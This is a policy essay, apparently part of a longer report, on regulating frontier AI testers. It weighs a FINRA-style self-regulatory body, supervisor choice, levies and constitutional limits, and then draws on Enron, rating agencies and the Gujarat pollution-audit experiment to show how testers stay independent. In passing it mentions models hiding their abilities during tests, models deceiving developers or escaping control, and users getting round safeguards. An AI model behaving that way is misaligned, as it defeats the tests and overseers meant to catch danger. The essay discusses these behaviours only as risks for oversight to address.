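A government can reduce the danger by setting a minimum standard for every assessment, so that testers who meet it compete on cost, speed and better methods. The federal bill requires the Under Secretary to write these minimums. It also lets the Under Secretary order an assessment to reproduce or validate an earlier one, which is the most direct way to find out whether a tester has been too lenient. The PCAOB must inspect the largest audit firms every year, but the bill sets no comparable schedule for checking IVOs. An Under Secretary with a small staff, or little interest in the scheme, could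 therefore go years without ordering a second assessment.

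## An industry-funded body supervised by the state

A developer can't shop for a lenient tester if the law sends every developer to the same one. American brokers are in roughly that position, because they must all belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private non-profit organisation, supervised by the SEC, that charges brokers fees, writes rules for them and punishes violations. Lawyers call such a body a self-regulatory organisation (SRO). In 2026 several people, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, proposed an SRO for frontier AI, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, helped to develop a similar plan.

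### How FINRA works

The SEC has governed American securities markets through SROs since 1934. Stock exchanges are SROs too, and a company that dislikes one exchange's rules can list its shares on another. Thomas points out that brokers have no such choice, because FINRA is the only body they can register with. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd*, Congress didn't generally require brokers to join an SRO until 1983.

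FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) reports 156 large member firms and 2,847 small ones. Industry fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's. FINRA also collects fines, and if it could spend them freely, it would have a financial motive to punish firms. It therefore accounts for fines separately from its operating budget and restricts their use (FINRA, 2026), though critics still see a conflict of interest.

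Small changes to FINRA's rules take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes first need public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. In the summer of 2026, for example, FINRA wanted to stop requiring a senior manager to approve certain late changes to bulk orders. Although this check was modest, FINRA had to file a proposal and give the public until 11 August to send comments to the SEC.

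FINRA's examiners inspect member firms and investigate suspected violations. Suppose they find that a broker sold risky bonds to retired customers who had asked for safe ones, and that his firm ignored the complaints. FINRA can fine the firm, make it repay the customers, and suspend the broker or bar him permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

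### FINRA's board and the scandal behind it

FINRA's board has 22 to 25 members. The chief executive holds one seat, industry governors hold ten, and public governors, who may not have material business ties to the industry, hold the rest. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors: three from small firms, one from mid-size firms and three from large firms. The board appoints the other three industry governors and all the public governors from candidates its nominating committee recommends.

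The public majority originated in a scandal at FINRA's predecessor, NASD, which owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed its dealers. Dealers then quoted share prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 two finance researchers, William Christie and Paul Schultz, showed that dealers in many leading Nasdaq shares almost never used the odd eighths, so the gap between their buying and selling prices rarely fell below a quarter of a dollar. A customer who bought 1,000 shares and later sold them lost about $250 to that gap, instead of $125 with a gap of one eighth.

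In August 1996 the SEC found that NASD had failed to oversee the market properly and that dealers had undue influence over its regulatory work. NASD had to accept 14 undertakings, including one on public representation in its governance, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026).

On 2 November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors regain the majority on its board. The board would have 13 to 20 members, with industry governors outnumbering public ones by one or two. Only the audit committee would be guaranteed to keep its public majority. FINRA argues that the conflicts behind the 1996 order ended when NASD gave up Nasdaq in 2006, and that FINRA's professional staff, rather than its member firms, control enforcement decisions.

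The point about Nasdaq is fair, but brokers still benefit from mild rules, whoever owns the stock exchange. An AI law could itself require the independent majority, so that the body and its supervisor could not agree to remove it once people had forgotten the reason for it.

### The plans for an AI version

Under the plan in Thomas's April 2026 article, Congress would give legal powers to the Frontier Model Forum, an association through which developers already coordinate on managing risk. Every major American developer except xAI belonged to it at the time. The Forum could set minimum testing periods or require developers to spend a minimum share of revenue on safety. If a model scored above a threshold on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to complete further tests before releasing it. A developer that released the model without completing those tests could be fined and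 have to withdraw it temporarily.

Google took up the idea in a June white paper and called its version a "FARO", according to Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). That article, published in July, also revised Thomas's own design.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a standards body to test AI models. At first, developers would voluntarily share their strongest models with it up to 30 days before release, the same limit as in Trump's June order. The body would test them for cyber and biological dangers, deception and attempts to get round safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter, and could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

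In the voluntary stage, 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could hand over a model three days before release and still claim to be taking part, although no tester could do much with it in that time.

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which carried the report, adds that the plan would give Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger role in setting safety standards. Banks wanted protection from AI-assisted cyberattacks, and developers wanted an end to improvised government intervention.

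| | Thomas, April | Thomas, July | Hassabis | Bessent's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | A new agency | An agency built from part of CAISI | Federal government | SEC |
| Board | One seat per developer, plus independents | Developers elect a minority | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Not public |
| Money | Fees from developers | Levy on computing providers | Mostly from industry | Unclear |
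| Who is covered | Companies above set levels of computation, revenue or spending | Companies with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations | Companies whose models reach set benchmark scores | Not public |
| Compulsory | Yes | Yes | After a voluntary stage | Unclear |

#### What happened to Bessent's plan

When Bloomberg reported on the plan in July, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it and Trump had not seen it. The administration does not appear to have announced a decision on it since. It instead chose a voluntary arrangement, the Accord of 29 September, and within days Bessent himself was calling on AI companies to police themselves, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*.

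In early October Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force on AI. It has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on the risks and what the federal government should do about them. Clayton used to chair the SEC, so he knows FINRA well. But a few days before his appointment he argued that consumer-protection and product-liability laws can already address harms from AI (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*). He could still revive the plan, but nothing he has said publicly suggests he will.

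### Choosing a supervisor

The supervisor in Thomas's July design would approve the SRO's rules and budget, hear appeals, decide which developers must join, and punish the SRO if it neglected its work. The SEC has done most of this for FINRA, and no other agency has as much experience supervising SROs. But it lacks the specialists and security clearances to judge whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Thomas also rejects the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission because he thinks they are too politically controversial.

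He proposes splitting CAISI. The staff who test frontier models would become the core of a regulator within the Commerce Department, and those who write voluntary standards would stay where they are. In April he preferred a new agency, partly to leave CAISI's existing work alone, but by July he had concluded that creating one could take years.

The Commerce Department promotes American business, so it is an odd place to put a regulator. Thomas accepts this because he expects any supervisor to follow the party in power. He writes that after *Trump v. Slaughter*, the case about Trump's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Independence would therefore have to come from the SRO's board.

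The supervisor would also need a way to make the SRO act, because an SRO's easiest course is to write one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stop. In the electricity industry, federal regulators can order the SRO for grid reliability to propose a standard on a particular problem, but can't penalise it for proposing a poor one. The SEC can rewrite an SRO's rules itself. Thomas would give the supervisor both powers. If researchers discovered in March that models were hiding their abilities during tests, the supervisor could give the SRO until June to propose a rule, and impose its own if the proposal was inadequate.

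The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, published an essay proposing to divide supervision among several agencies. A private body for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier models and set minimum standards for all the bodies. Officials who already work on disease would be better able than a general AI regulator to notice a poor biology test.

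But no federal department specialises in the danger that models will deceive their developers or escape their control. A general-purpose model would also need several reviews before release, each with its own staff and timetable. And the Cato plan would let evaluators within a field compete, which brings back the risk that developers choose the easiest one. The essay acknowledges this risk and relies on CAISI's minimum standards to contain it.

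### Who sits on the board

In April, Thomas proposed giving every member company a seat on the board. With twelve developers, the board would need at least thirteen independent governors to outvote them, which would make it too large to work well. In July, he therefore proposed that the developers elect a smaller number of industry governors, whom the independents would outnumber by two or three. Election would also make it harder for one company to push for rules that mainly hurt its rivals. The governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

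A new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independents, and the supervisor could veto the choice. Thomas wants independents whom the industry respects, and this procedure would probably produce them. But it would also give the industry a veto over the people meant to restrain it. If there were six industry governors, any three could block a candidate known for criticising developers. A law could limit that veto by letting the remaining independents fill a seat alone after the industry had rejected two qualified candidates.

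Hassabis wants leading technical experts on the board. Thomas prefers people with political judgement who are used to challenging companies, more like activist investors than eminent academics, because the board would approve rules and settle disputes while the staff drafted the rules and tested the models. That makes sense for most seats, but a board without any technical experts would have trouble telling when its staff were wrong, and some of the people drafting the rules would be on loan from the developers.

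### A levy on computation

Brokers pay for FINRA directly, and in April Thomas expected AI developers to fund their SRO the same way. In July he proposed charging computing providers, who would pass the cost on to all their customers. The statute would set a minimum and maximum levy as a percentage of spending on computation.

He assumes that a very good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year to employ. An SRO with 200 such engineers would need $200 million a year for their pay alone. If spending on computation came to $100 billion a year, a 0.2% levy on it would cover that amount.

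The charge on computation would also cover foreign and open-weight models that run on American computers. The law would have to specify how developers that own their data centres are charged, since they might otherwise pay nothing for computation they supply themselves. It would also need to set a high enough minimum rate, because the SRO would propose its own budget and industry governors might prefer a small one.

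*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, takes a stricter view. It would let the industry pay for shared testing equipment, but would not let AI companies' money influence the definitions of "safe" and "tested". It compares developers that fund their own evaluators to the companies that paid for credit ratings before 2008. A levy fixed by law is less open to this objection than a fee, because the developer can't take its money to another evaluator. The industry would still vote on the rules, though, and that may matter more than who pays.

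### Which models the rules would cover

Thomas would start with the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations and have the supervisor replace it later with a test of capability. Hassabis would use benchmark scores from the start, which would catch a dangerous model that was cheap to train.

But Hassabis would let the standards body choose the benchmarks and the passing scores. If developers had much influence over the body, they could set these to suit themselves, perhaps to cover a new rival or exempt one of their own products. Thomas would give this decision to the supervisor, and the Washington Examiner also argues that members should not control who falls under the rules. This seems right, and little would be lost, because the standards body could still give technical advice.

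#### Foreign developers

Hassabis, Google and Thomas all want the rules to cover foreign models. Thomas would not let foreign companies vote in the SRO or sit on its board, because their staff could not get American security clearances and Congress would be unlikely to let a Chinese company help test the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos. Under his proposal, the law would bar cloud companies and resellers from offering a foreign model until the SRO had certified the version they sold in the United States. Determined individuals could still reach uncertified models through servers abroad, but Thomas thinks the rule would cover most business use, which accounts for much of the risk.

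In the long run, he prefers an idea from Google's white paper, under which each country would test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals. Foreign governments would first have to trust the American body. The Council on Foreign Relations writers expect allies in Europe and Asia to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American organisation as a judge of international standards. But Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, thinks other countries may accept an independent system more readily than one run only by the US government, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). Both could be right, since a foreign government may distrust Washington and still not want to rely on Google and OpenAI.

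#### Open-weight models

A foreign company that gives its model away has little reason to apply for American approval, so Thomas would put the duty on the American businesses that run such models. The supervisor, rather than the SRO, would keep a public register of open-weight models that had passed its tests, and taxpayers would fund the first test of each. If a model failed, someone could add safeguards and pay for a second test. A company running a registered model would have to declare, under threat of a penalty, that it had not retrained the model to weaken the safeguards.

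A hospital or a bank would probably obey, but a criminal who had downloaded the model would not sign a declaration. The register therefore does little against the most dangerous users, but it stops respectable companies from using untested models just because they are free.

### Testing models or approving the testers

In Thomas's July design, the SRO would use its own examiners, as FINRA does. Its enforcement staff would test and audit every covered model, including those that only the developer's employees use, and a different team would design the tests. In April he had also considered a cheaper arrangement, in which outside auditors did the work and the SRO checked that they followed the right process. He preferred this to Hadfield's regulatory markets, in which he thinks the government would have to duplicate the testers' work to check their results.

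Hassabis combines the two. The standards body would write the tests and run some of them with federal agencies and the national laboratories, with help from outside auditors. It would consult developers about the tests at first, but later it would write tests they had never seen, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

If the SRO approved outside testers, it would become the licensor, and governors elected by the developers would help decide who may test the developers' models. That is still better than letting each developer hire its own tester, because a company that wanted a lenient tester would have to persuade the SRO to approve one that its rivals could use too. The conflict of interest would be smaller if only the independent governors voted on these approvals, or if the supervisor had to confirm them.

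Thomas adds a licence for individuals. A developer's "safety officers", the employees who sign off its evaluations, might need one from the SRO. An officer who approved a false result could lose the licence and be unable to do the same job elsewhere, while an honest officer who resigned could keep it and use it at another company. FINRA has a similar system for brokers, registering individual salespeople as well as firms.

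A body that does all the testing itself would also be very attractive to spies. It would have access to the unreleased models of every American frontier developer, and its reports would describe how to misuse them. FINRA's findings, as the Council on Foreign Relations piece notes, have never been a national security asset. The SRO would need secure buildings and cleared staff, and some of its findings might have to stay classified. Spreading the work among approved testers would reduce how much could be stolen from any one of them, but would create more targets.

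### Capture, small developers and antitrust law

With only a handful of members, an AI SRO could easily come to serve the companies it was meant to check. Thomas replies that rivals want each other inspected, because a rule that costs one developer $50 million may cost another $5 million, and the second will want it enforced. He also points out that a few large companies are easier to watch than thousands of brokers, among whom Bernie Madoff hid his fraud.

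The argument about rivals fails for a rule that all of them would find expensive, such as three extra months of testing before every release. Nasdaq's dealers were also competitors, and they all gained from wide gaps between buying and selling prices. A supervisor that can write and enforce rules itself is a better safeguard, if it is willing to do so. *Financial Crises Teach Us* (Steele, 2026), an essay for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, concludes that SROs can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

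Small brokers complain that FINRA's rules suit large firms. Thomas thinks this matters less in AI, because anyone who trains a frontier model already spends billions on computation. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and universities whose models fall below the frontier. A small company that runs someone else's open-weight model is a harder case, because it has to pay for compliance without a vote in the SRO. Thomas would leave the rules for these companies to the supervisor, so at least developers selling closed models wouldn't set them.

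Antitrust law is a more immediate obstacle. If five competing developers agreed to delay their next models by two months, they would have to show that they were not simply restricting supply. Congress exempted brokers' joint rule-making by putting it under the SEC, and an AI law could do the same for agreements on safety. Thomas suggests that, until then, the president use the Defense Production Act, which can protect voluntary industry agreements from antitrust claims. Developers could then form a provisional SRO, and the government could buy AI only from companies that followed the SRO's standards. The exemption should cover only safety, because developers who meet to discuss testing dates could otherwise end up discussing prices.

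### Constitutional limits

Congress cannot give a private organisation coercive power without public supervision. Courts have accepted private regulators as long as a public authority keeps the final say, a principle known as the private nondelegation doctrine. Thomas therefore requires the supervisor to approve every rule and lets it enforce the rules directly.

*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* shows how the doctrine can limit punishments. FINRA tried to expel Alpine, a brokerage firm, through an expedited procedure. According to the Cato Institute essay, a federal appeals court concluded early in the case that FINRA probably could not do this before the SEC had reviewed the merits. Expulsion could have ended Alpine's business before any government official had considered whether it was justified.

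An AI body that blocked a release would have similar power over a developer. Waiting for the supervisor could take months, and by then a rival might have released something better. The Cato essay suggests fixed deadlines for the review, and possibly letting the developer release the model with temporary safeguards during an appeal. Releasing the model during an appeal would be reasonable if the dispute were about incomplete records, but reckless if the tester had found that the model gave real help with a biological weapon, so the law would need an exception for the most serious findings.

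The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise, objects more broadly that FINRA enforces federal law even though its leaders were not appointed as the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires. Under that clause, people who exercise real executive authority must be appointed through a process that involves Congress, such as Senate confirmation. If the courts accepted this argument, both FINRA and any body modelled on it would be vulnerable to legal challenge.

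It is especially awkward for Thomas, who counts it as an advantage that the president could not remove the SRO's board. The more the scheme depends on the board's independence, the more its members look like improperly appointed officials. Congress could have a cabinet secretary appoint them, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* they might then be as easy to dismiss as the heads of an agency.

In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that people are entitled to a jury trial when the SEC seeks civil penalties against them for securities fraud. *Between Contract and Command* (2026), an article in the *Wayne Law Review*'s online edition, considers how the constitutional right to a jury limits FINRA. This right would have little effect on an AI SRO that only tested models, but it might limit one that imposed large fines.

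Frazier takes the case for using private experts seriously but considers it incomplete, because self-regulation of this kind has failed in similar ways before and its supporters may underestimate the constitutional barriers.

The remedy for these legal problems is closer government control, which gradually removes the reason for having an SRO. William Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the 1930s, wanted exchanges to lead while the government kept "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". Gaps later appeared in how the exchanges regulated, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over their rules and punishments. Government control is still growing. On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of market trading that the exchanges and FINRA run together (CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*).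 The SEC found that spreading control over 29 SROs had made the system hard to administer, according to The National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*.

The Cato essay proposes deciding in advance which powers stay with the government. Private bodies would do the research, testing and auditing, while a federal agency would decide whether to impose penalties or block releases, or at least promptly review such decisions before they took effect. The Washington Examiner describes the principle as "delegate expertise, not sovereignty". The SRO could report that a model was too dangerous to release, but a federal official would have to sign the order blocking it. This would make the order easier to defend in court, but the president could dismiss an official who refused to withdraw it.

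## Independence: who chooses, pays and can dismiss the tester

A tester with a licence may still depend on the developer it tests for its next contract, whether a federal agency or an industry body granted the licence. Both the FRONTIER Act and the White House Accord call for independent reviewers, but the word means little until someone defines it. Five questions cover most of what matters:

1. Who selects the tester?
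2. Who pays it?
3. Who can end the engagement, or have a particular person taken off it?
4. What else does the tester sell to the developer?
5. Where did its staff work before, and where will they probably work next?

A tester can be independent of the developer in some ways but not others. A non-profit funded by donations takes no fee from the developer, but it may still need the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model. Finance has tried changing several of the arrangements for who chooses, pays and can dismiss outside assessors, and researchers have measured some of the results.

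### Arthur Andersen and Enron

From 1985 until it collapsed in December 2001, Enron chose and paid its own auditor, Arthur Andersen. In 2000 Enron paid the firm $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, so its staff sometimes checked their colleagues' work. Several of Enron's finance executives had come from Andersen, including Richard Causey, the chief accounting officer.

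In February 2001 senior partners at Andersen, Enron's auditor, met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client despite its aggressive accounting. They decided to keep it, and an email summarising the meeting mentioned that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year. At about the same time Carl Bass, one of the experts who advised Andersen's auditors on difficult questions, was objecting to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained about him, and in March Andersen took him off its work for the company. In November Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by almost $600 million.

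Enron supplied little more than half of one per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, but it was by far the most important client of David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit in Houston. A regulator who looked only at the firm's revenue would have concluded that Andersen could easily afford to lose Enron, and would have missed how much Duncan depended on it. The same could happen if a large accounting firm tested an AI developer. The regulator would need to know how much the developer's business mattered to the people who signed the report, as well as to the firm.

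Studies of many companies give a less clear picture than Enron alone. In 2002 Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson found that companies that bought more consulting from their auditors were more likely to adjust their profits to meet forecasts. Other researchers soon retested this with different measures and found little or no connection. Consulting fees may matter less than the audit contract itself, which a client can also take away.

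### The rules that followed

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the same law that created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, changed some of the answers to the five questions for American auditors:

- **Selection and dismissal.** A committee of independent directors, rather than the company's managers, hires the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work.
- **Other services.** An auditor may not keep a client's books, design its financial computer systems, value its assets or run its internal audit, among other things. It may still give tax advice if the committee approves.
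- **Rotation.** The partner who leads the audit and the partner who reviews it must hand over to others after five years. The firm may stay.
- **Cooling-off.** A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or top finance officers worked on that company's audit for the firm during the previous year.

Causey had joined Enron in 1991, so the cooling-off rule would not have applied to him. Congress also did not require companies to change their audit firm. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) notes that three former chairmen of the SEC had testified in favour of this. The European Union later required it, generally after ten years, though member states can allow longer. Companies still pay their own auditors in both the United States and the European Union.

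The ban on other services would be the easiest of these rules to copy. It would stop a tester from designing a developer's safeguards one year and assessing them the next, which is the danger with Goodfire's work at OpenAI. Rotation would be harder to copy, because a tester with three virologists can't keep replacing the one who leads its biology work.

The committee of independent directors would probably do less for AI than it has done for accounting. Shareholders are among the main victims of false accounts, so directors who represent them have good reason to want an honest audit. The victims of an AI-assisted epidemic would mostly be people with no connection to the company. Directors serving a developer's shareholders might therefore prefer a tester who didn't delay a profitable release. The Accord sends the auditor's reports to a committee like this, which is better than sending them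 only to the managers but doesn't give the public a say in choosing the auditor.

### When rating agencies changed who paid them

John Moody began selling credit ratings to investors in 1909, and for about sixty years investors paid for them. Then the agencies began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. A common explanation is that photocopiers let one investor buy a book of ratings and share it with many others.

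In the early 1970s Moody's was already charging issuers for corporate bond ratings, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. In a 2012 study, John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after that change. Standard & Poor's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid for them. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds where the agency had more reason to please the issuer, because it could expect higher fees or because the bond was of lower quality.

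Both agencies rated the same bonds, so a general improvement in the bonds cannot explain the result. However, Standard & Poor's chose when to switch and may have changed its methods at the same time. The study shows that ratings rose once issuers paid, but the higher ratings were not necessarily wrong, because the earlier ones may have been too harsh.

Two other studies, which Duflo and colleagues cite, help address that doubt. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers paid and one that investors paid. The gap was larger where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at a single agency that rated collateralised debt obligations, which are securities made from bundles of debts. One team rated new securities and had to think about winning business, while the other monitored them afterwards. The monitoring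 team was more accurate, and securities on which the teams disagreed more were more likely to be downgraded later. Both teams had access to the same company's expertise, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain the difference in accuracy.

A rating agency with a different source of income may also improve its rivals' ratings. In 2014 Han Xia found that Standard & Poor's ratings of a company became more informative after Egan-Jones, a small agency paid by investors, started rating the same company. An AI developer's usual tester might likewise take more care if it knew a tester with a different source of income would examine the same model.

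#### The counterexample of product testing

Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical goods, and its mark is widely trusted. AI Frontiers argues that the tester stays honest under this arrangement because the person who buys a product is usually the person a fault would hurt. People buying a kettle want a reliable safety mark, so manufacturers pay for rigorous tests. Much of the harm from an AI model would fall on people who never bought it, so its customers have less reason to demand such tests.

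That explanation is incomplete, because the investors who bought overrated mortgage securities lost money themselves. Many of them needed high ratings because regulations let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities and restricted some funds to buying them. These buyers benefited from a generous rating, at least until the security failed. An AI test required by law would have a similar effect, since a developer would want the certificate for its legal value even if no customer trusted it. Rating agencies are therefore probably the better guide to what would happen if developers chose and paid their testers.

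### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The most direct evidence on how to fix the problem comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the plant and to the state's pollution board.

The auditors already had to meet conditions like those of a licence. Each team needed four members with suitable degrees, and the board recertified it every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years running. The board could decertify an auditor who filed false reports.

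Hardly anyone believed the reports. Auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300), and the plants that disclosed what they had paid reported about 24,000 on average. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a fuller account of the project for its funder, puts the cost of a thorough audit at 20,000 to 40,000 rupees. Audits of textile plants, which made up most of the sample, were near the top of that range. At the prices they charged, some auditors could hardly have taken all the measurements. Several of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit business because they couldn't do accurate work at a profit.

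#### The experiment

In 2009 and 2010 Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system together with the pollution board. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put about half of them, 233, under new rules. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
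- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent technical institutions back-checked a random 20% of the visits, meaning that they returned unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year auditors earned more if the back-checks showed that they had been accurate. The most accurate third received 52,500 rupees, the middle third 40,000 and the least accurate 35,000.

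The researchers also sent engineers to measure pollution at plants under the old rules, so they could check the auditors' readings in both groups. Under the old rules, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. For soot and dust, 73% of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band under the limit, compared with only 19% of the engineers' readings.

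The new rules reduced false passes by 23 percentage points, or 80%. They also reduced pollution, which about six months after the last audits was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others. An honest report is useful only if somebody acts on it, and the pollution board kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, which were the ones that improved most.

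#### Which part deserves the credit

The experiment shows that the package worked, but not how much each part contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all the parts at once. A government that copied only the central fund or only the random assignment could not cite Gujarat as proof that its scheme would work.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest or more skilful auditors. Tighter certification is also an unlikely remedy, since both groups had the same certification rules and one still produced many false reports. Duflo and colleagues found signs that paying for accuracy brought a further improvement in the second year, but this evidence is weaker because they did not randomise that part separately.

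The project also tried sending government inspectors to a random half of the plants about four times a year instead of two. Inspectors cited these plants for more violations, but in the preliminary results the plants did not pollute significantly less. The researchers think the threat of punishment was still too many steps away from the inspection.

Duflo and colleagues recommended that the board assign auditors at random, fix their pay and back-check their work, and in 2015 Gujarat reformed its audit scheme along these lines. They warn that their results may not hold in other industries. Unlike in AI testing, a second engineer can put a probe into the same chimney a week later and take another reading. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors, while AI has only a handful of developers and testers.

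### What an honest report can cost a tester

A small calculation, with invented figures, shows why the power to dismiss matters so much. A tester earns a margin of $2 million each time it assesses a certain developer, and can expect nine more assessments if it keeps the client. If it passes the developer's new model, there is a 5% chance that the developer will replace it. If it reports a serious danger, the chance is 50%. Leaving interest aside, honesty costs the tester on average:

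(0.50 − 0.05) × 9 × $2 million = $8.1 million

The tester also risks a penalty if someone discovers that it passed a dangerous model. If the chance of discovery is 20%, a penalty deters the false pass only if a fifth of it is more than $8.1 million, so the full penalty must exceed $40.5 million. That is more than twenty times what the tester earns from one assessment and probably more than a small firm owns. If back-checks raised the chance of discovery to 60%, a penalty above $13.5 million would be enough.

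The threat of losing its licence might not deter the tester either. If this developer is its only client, the licence is worth at most the $18 million it hopes to earn from the nine assessments. A 20% chance of losing the licence is then an expected loss of less than $4 million, so a false pass is still more profitable. A tester with four such clients would have about $72 million at stake and an expected loss of roughly $14 million, which is more than it would lose by reporting honestly. Revocation therefore works best as a deterrent for testers with several clients, provided that a harsh report on one developer does not drive the others away.

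It is simpler to remove the cost. Suppose the law appoints the tester for all ten assessments, and the developer can neither end the term early nor renew it. The chance of dismissal is then zero after a harsh report and zero after a mild one, so honesty costs nothing:

(0 − 0) × 9 × $2 million = $0

Random assignment has the same effect. If a regulator picks a tester at random for each assessment, this tester might expect to get only two of the next nine, but its report on the first model would not change that number.

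Changing only who pays would achieve much less. If a public fund paid the $2 million and the developer still chose the tester, an honest tester would still lose $8.1 million. But a developer could safely pay the bill itself if it had no say over the tester or the fee. This is a reason to use an industry levy alongside independent selection rather than in place of it.

Assignment does not make testers diligent. If a tester could save $500,000 by skipping half the work, and had a 20% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $2.5 million to deter it. But a firm could more easily pay $2.5 million than $40.5 million, so back-checks and fines become practical once the developer can no longer reward leniency.

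### The assignment board that Congress considered

American senators tried to do this for credit ratings after the financial crisis. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for Senator Al Franken's proposal to create a board under the SEC, made up mostly of investor representatives. The board would have chosen which agency first rated each new structured security, such as a bundle of mortgages. It could have used a lottery or a rota, and could have considered the accuracy of each agency's earlier ratings. The seller would still have paid for the rating, and could have bought further ratings from agencies it chose.

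The final Dodd-Frank Act did not create the board but required the SEC to study the idea and then set up a system of assignment, though only as far as the SEC considered such a system necessary or appropriate. The SEC's staff published their study in December 2012 and recommended a public discussion as the next step. The SEC held one in May 2013 and took the idea no further.

The SEC never issued a formal decision against the board, so its reasons have to be inferred from that debate. Critics argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve. Investors might treat an assigned rating as officially approved, just when Congress wanted them to rely less on ratings. The board would have had trouble judging accuracy, because a bond may take years to fail. Board members would also have had their own interests, since an investor who already owns a security gains nothing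 from a low rating. The SEC could also choose milder measures, and in 2014 it adopted rules to keep sales and marketing staff from influencing ratings.

Complacency is a serious worry, but Gujarat suggests a way to address it. Auditors there had guaranteed work, but their work was also back-checked and their pay depended on accuracy. In AI, accuracy would be difficult to judge for rare catastrophes but easier for many of the failures that lead to them. If a tester declared a filter sound in March and a student got round it in April, the board could mark the tester down without waiting years.

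#### Assigning testers to a few developers

A lottery is more awkward with six developers and four testers than with thousands of bonds. A developer whose new model is unusually good at biology might draw a tester that specialises in hacking. The board could avoid this by holding a separate draw for each kind of danger. It would also need to hear objections, for example when the tester drawn was advising one of the developer's competitors. The developer should have to give a reason, and the board should decide whether to accept it. Otherwise the developer could keep objecting until it drew the tester it wanted.

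Terms should be long enough for testers to learn how a developer works and then use that knowledge. METR needed about eleven weeks at Anthropic to study a single subject. A three-year term that the developer could not renew would give a tester enough time, and a second tester could start a few months before the first left. British financial regulators already appoint outside experts for single investigations under section 166, so much of the paperwork would be familiar to them.

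Assigning auditors has not always worked well in England. For decades a public body, the Audit Commission, appointed the auditors of local councils, and since its abolition a company set up by the councils' association has done so for almost all of them. For the financial year 2022–23, only about 1% of councils and other local bodies published audited accounts on time, partly because fees were low and qualified auditors were scarce. An AI board that set fees too low would get late reports or have trouble finding testers. In Gujarat, by contrast, more auditors volunteered than the researchers needed, probably because the fixed fee was near the top of the market.

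### The FRONTIER Act's answers

The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill on licensed IVOs, leaves most of these matters to the developer or to later regulations. It sets different rules for the IVO, which judges the safeguards, and the unlicensed auditor, who checks compliance.

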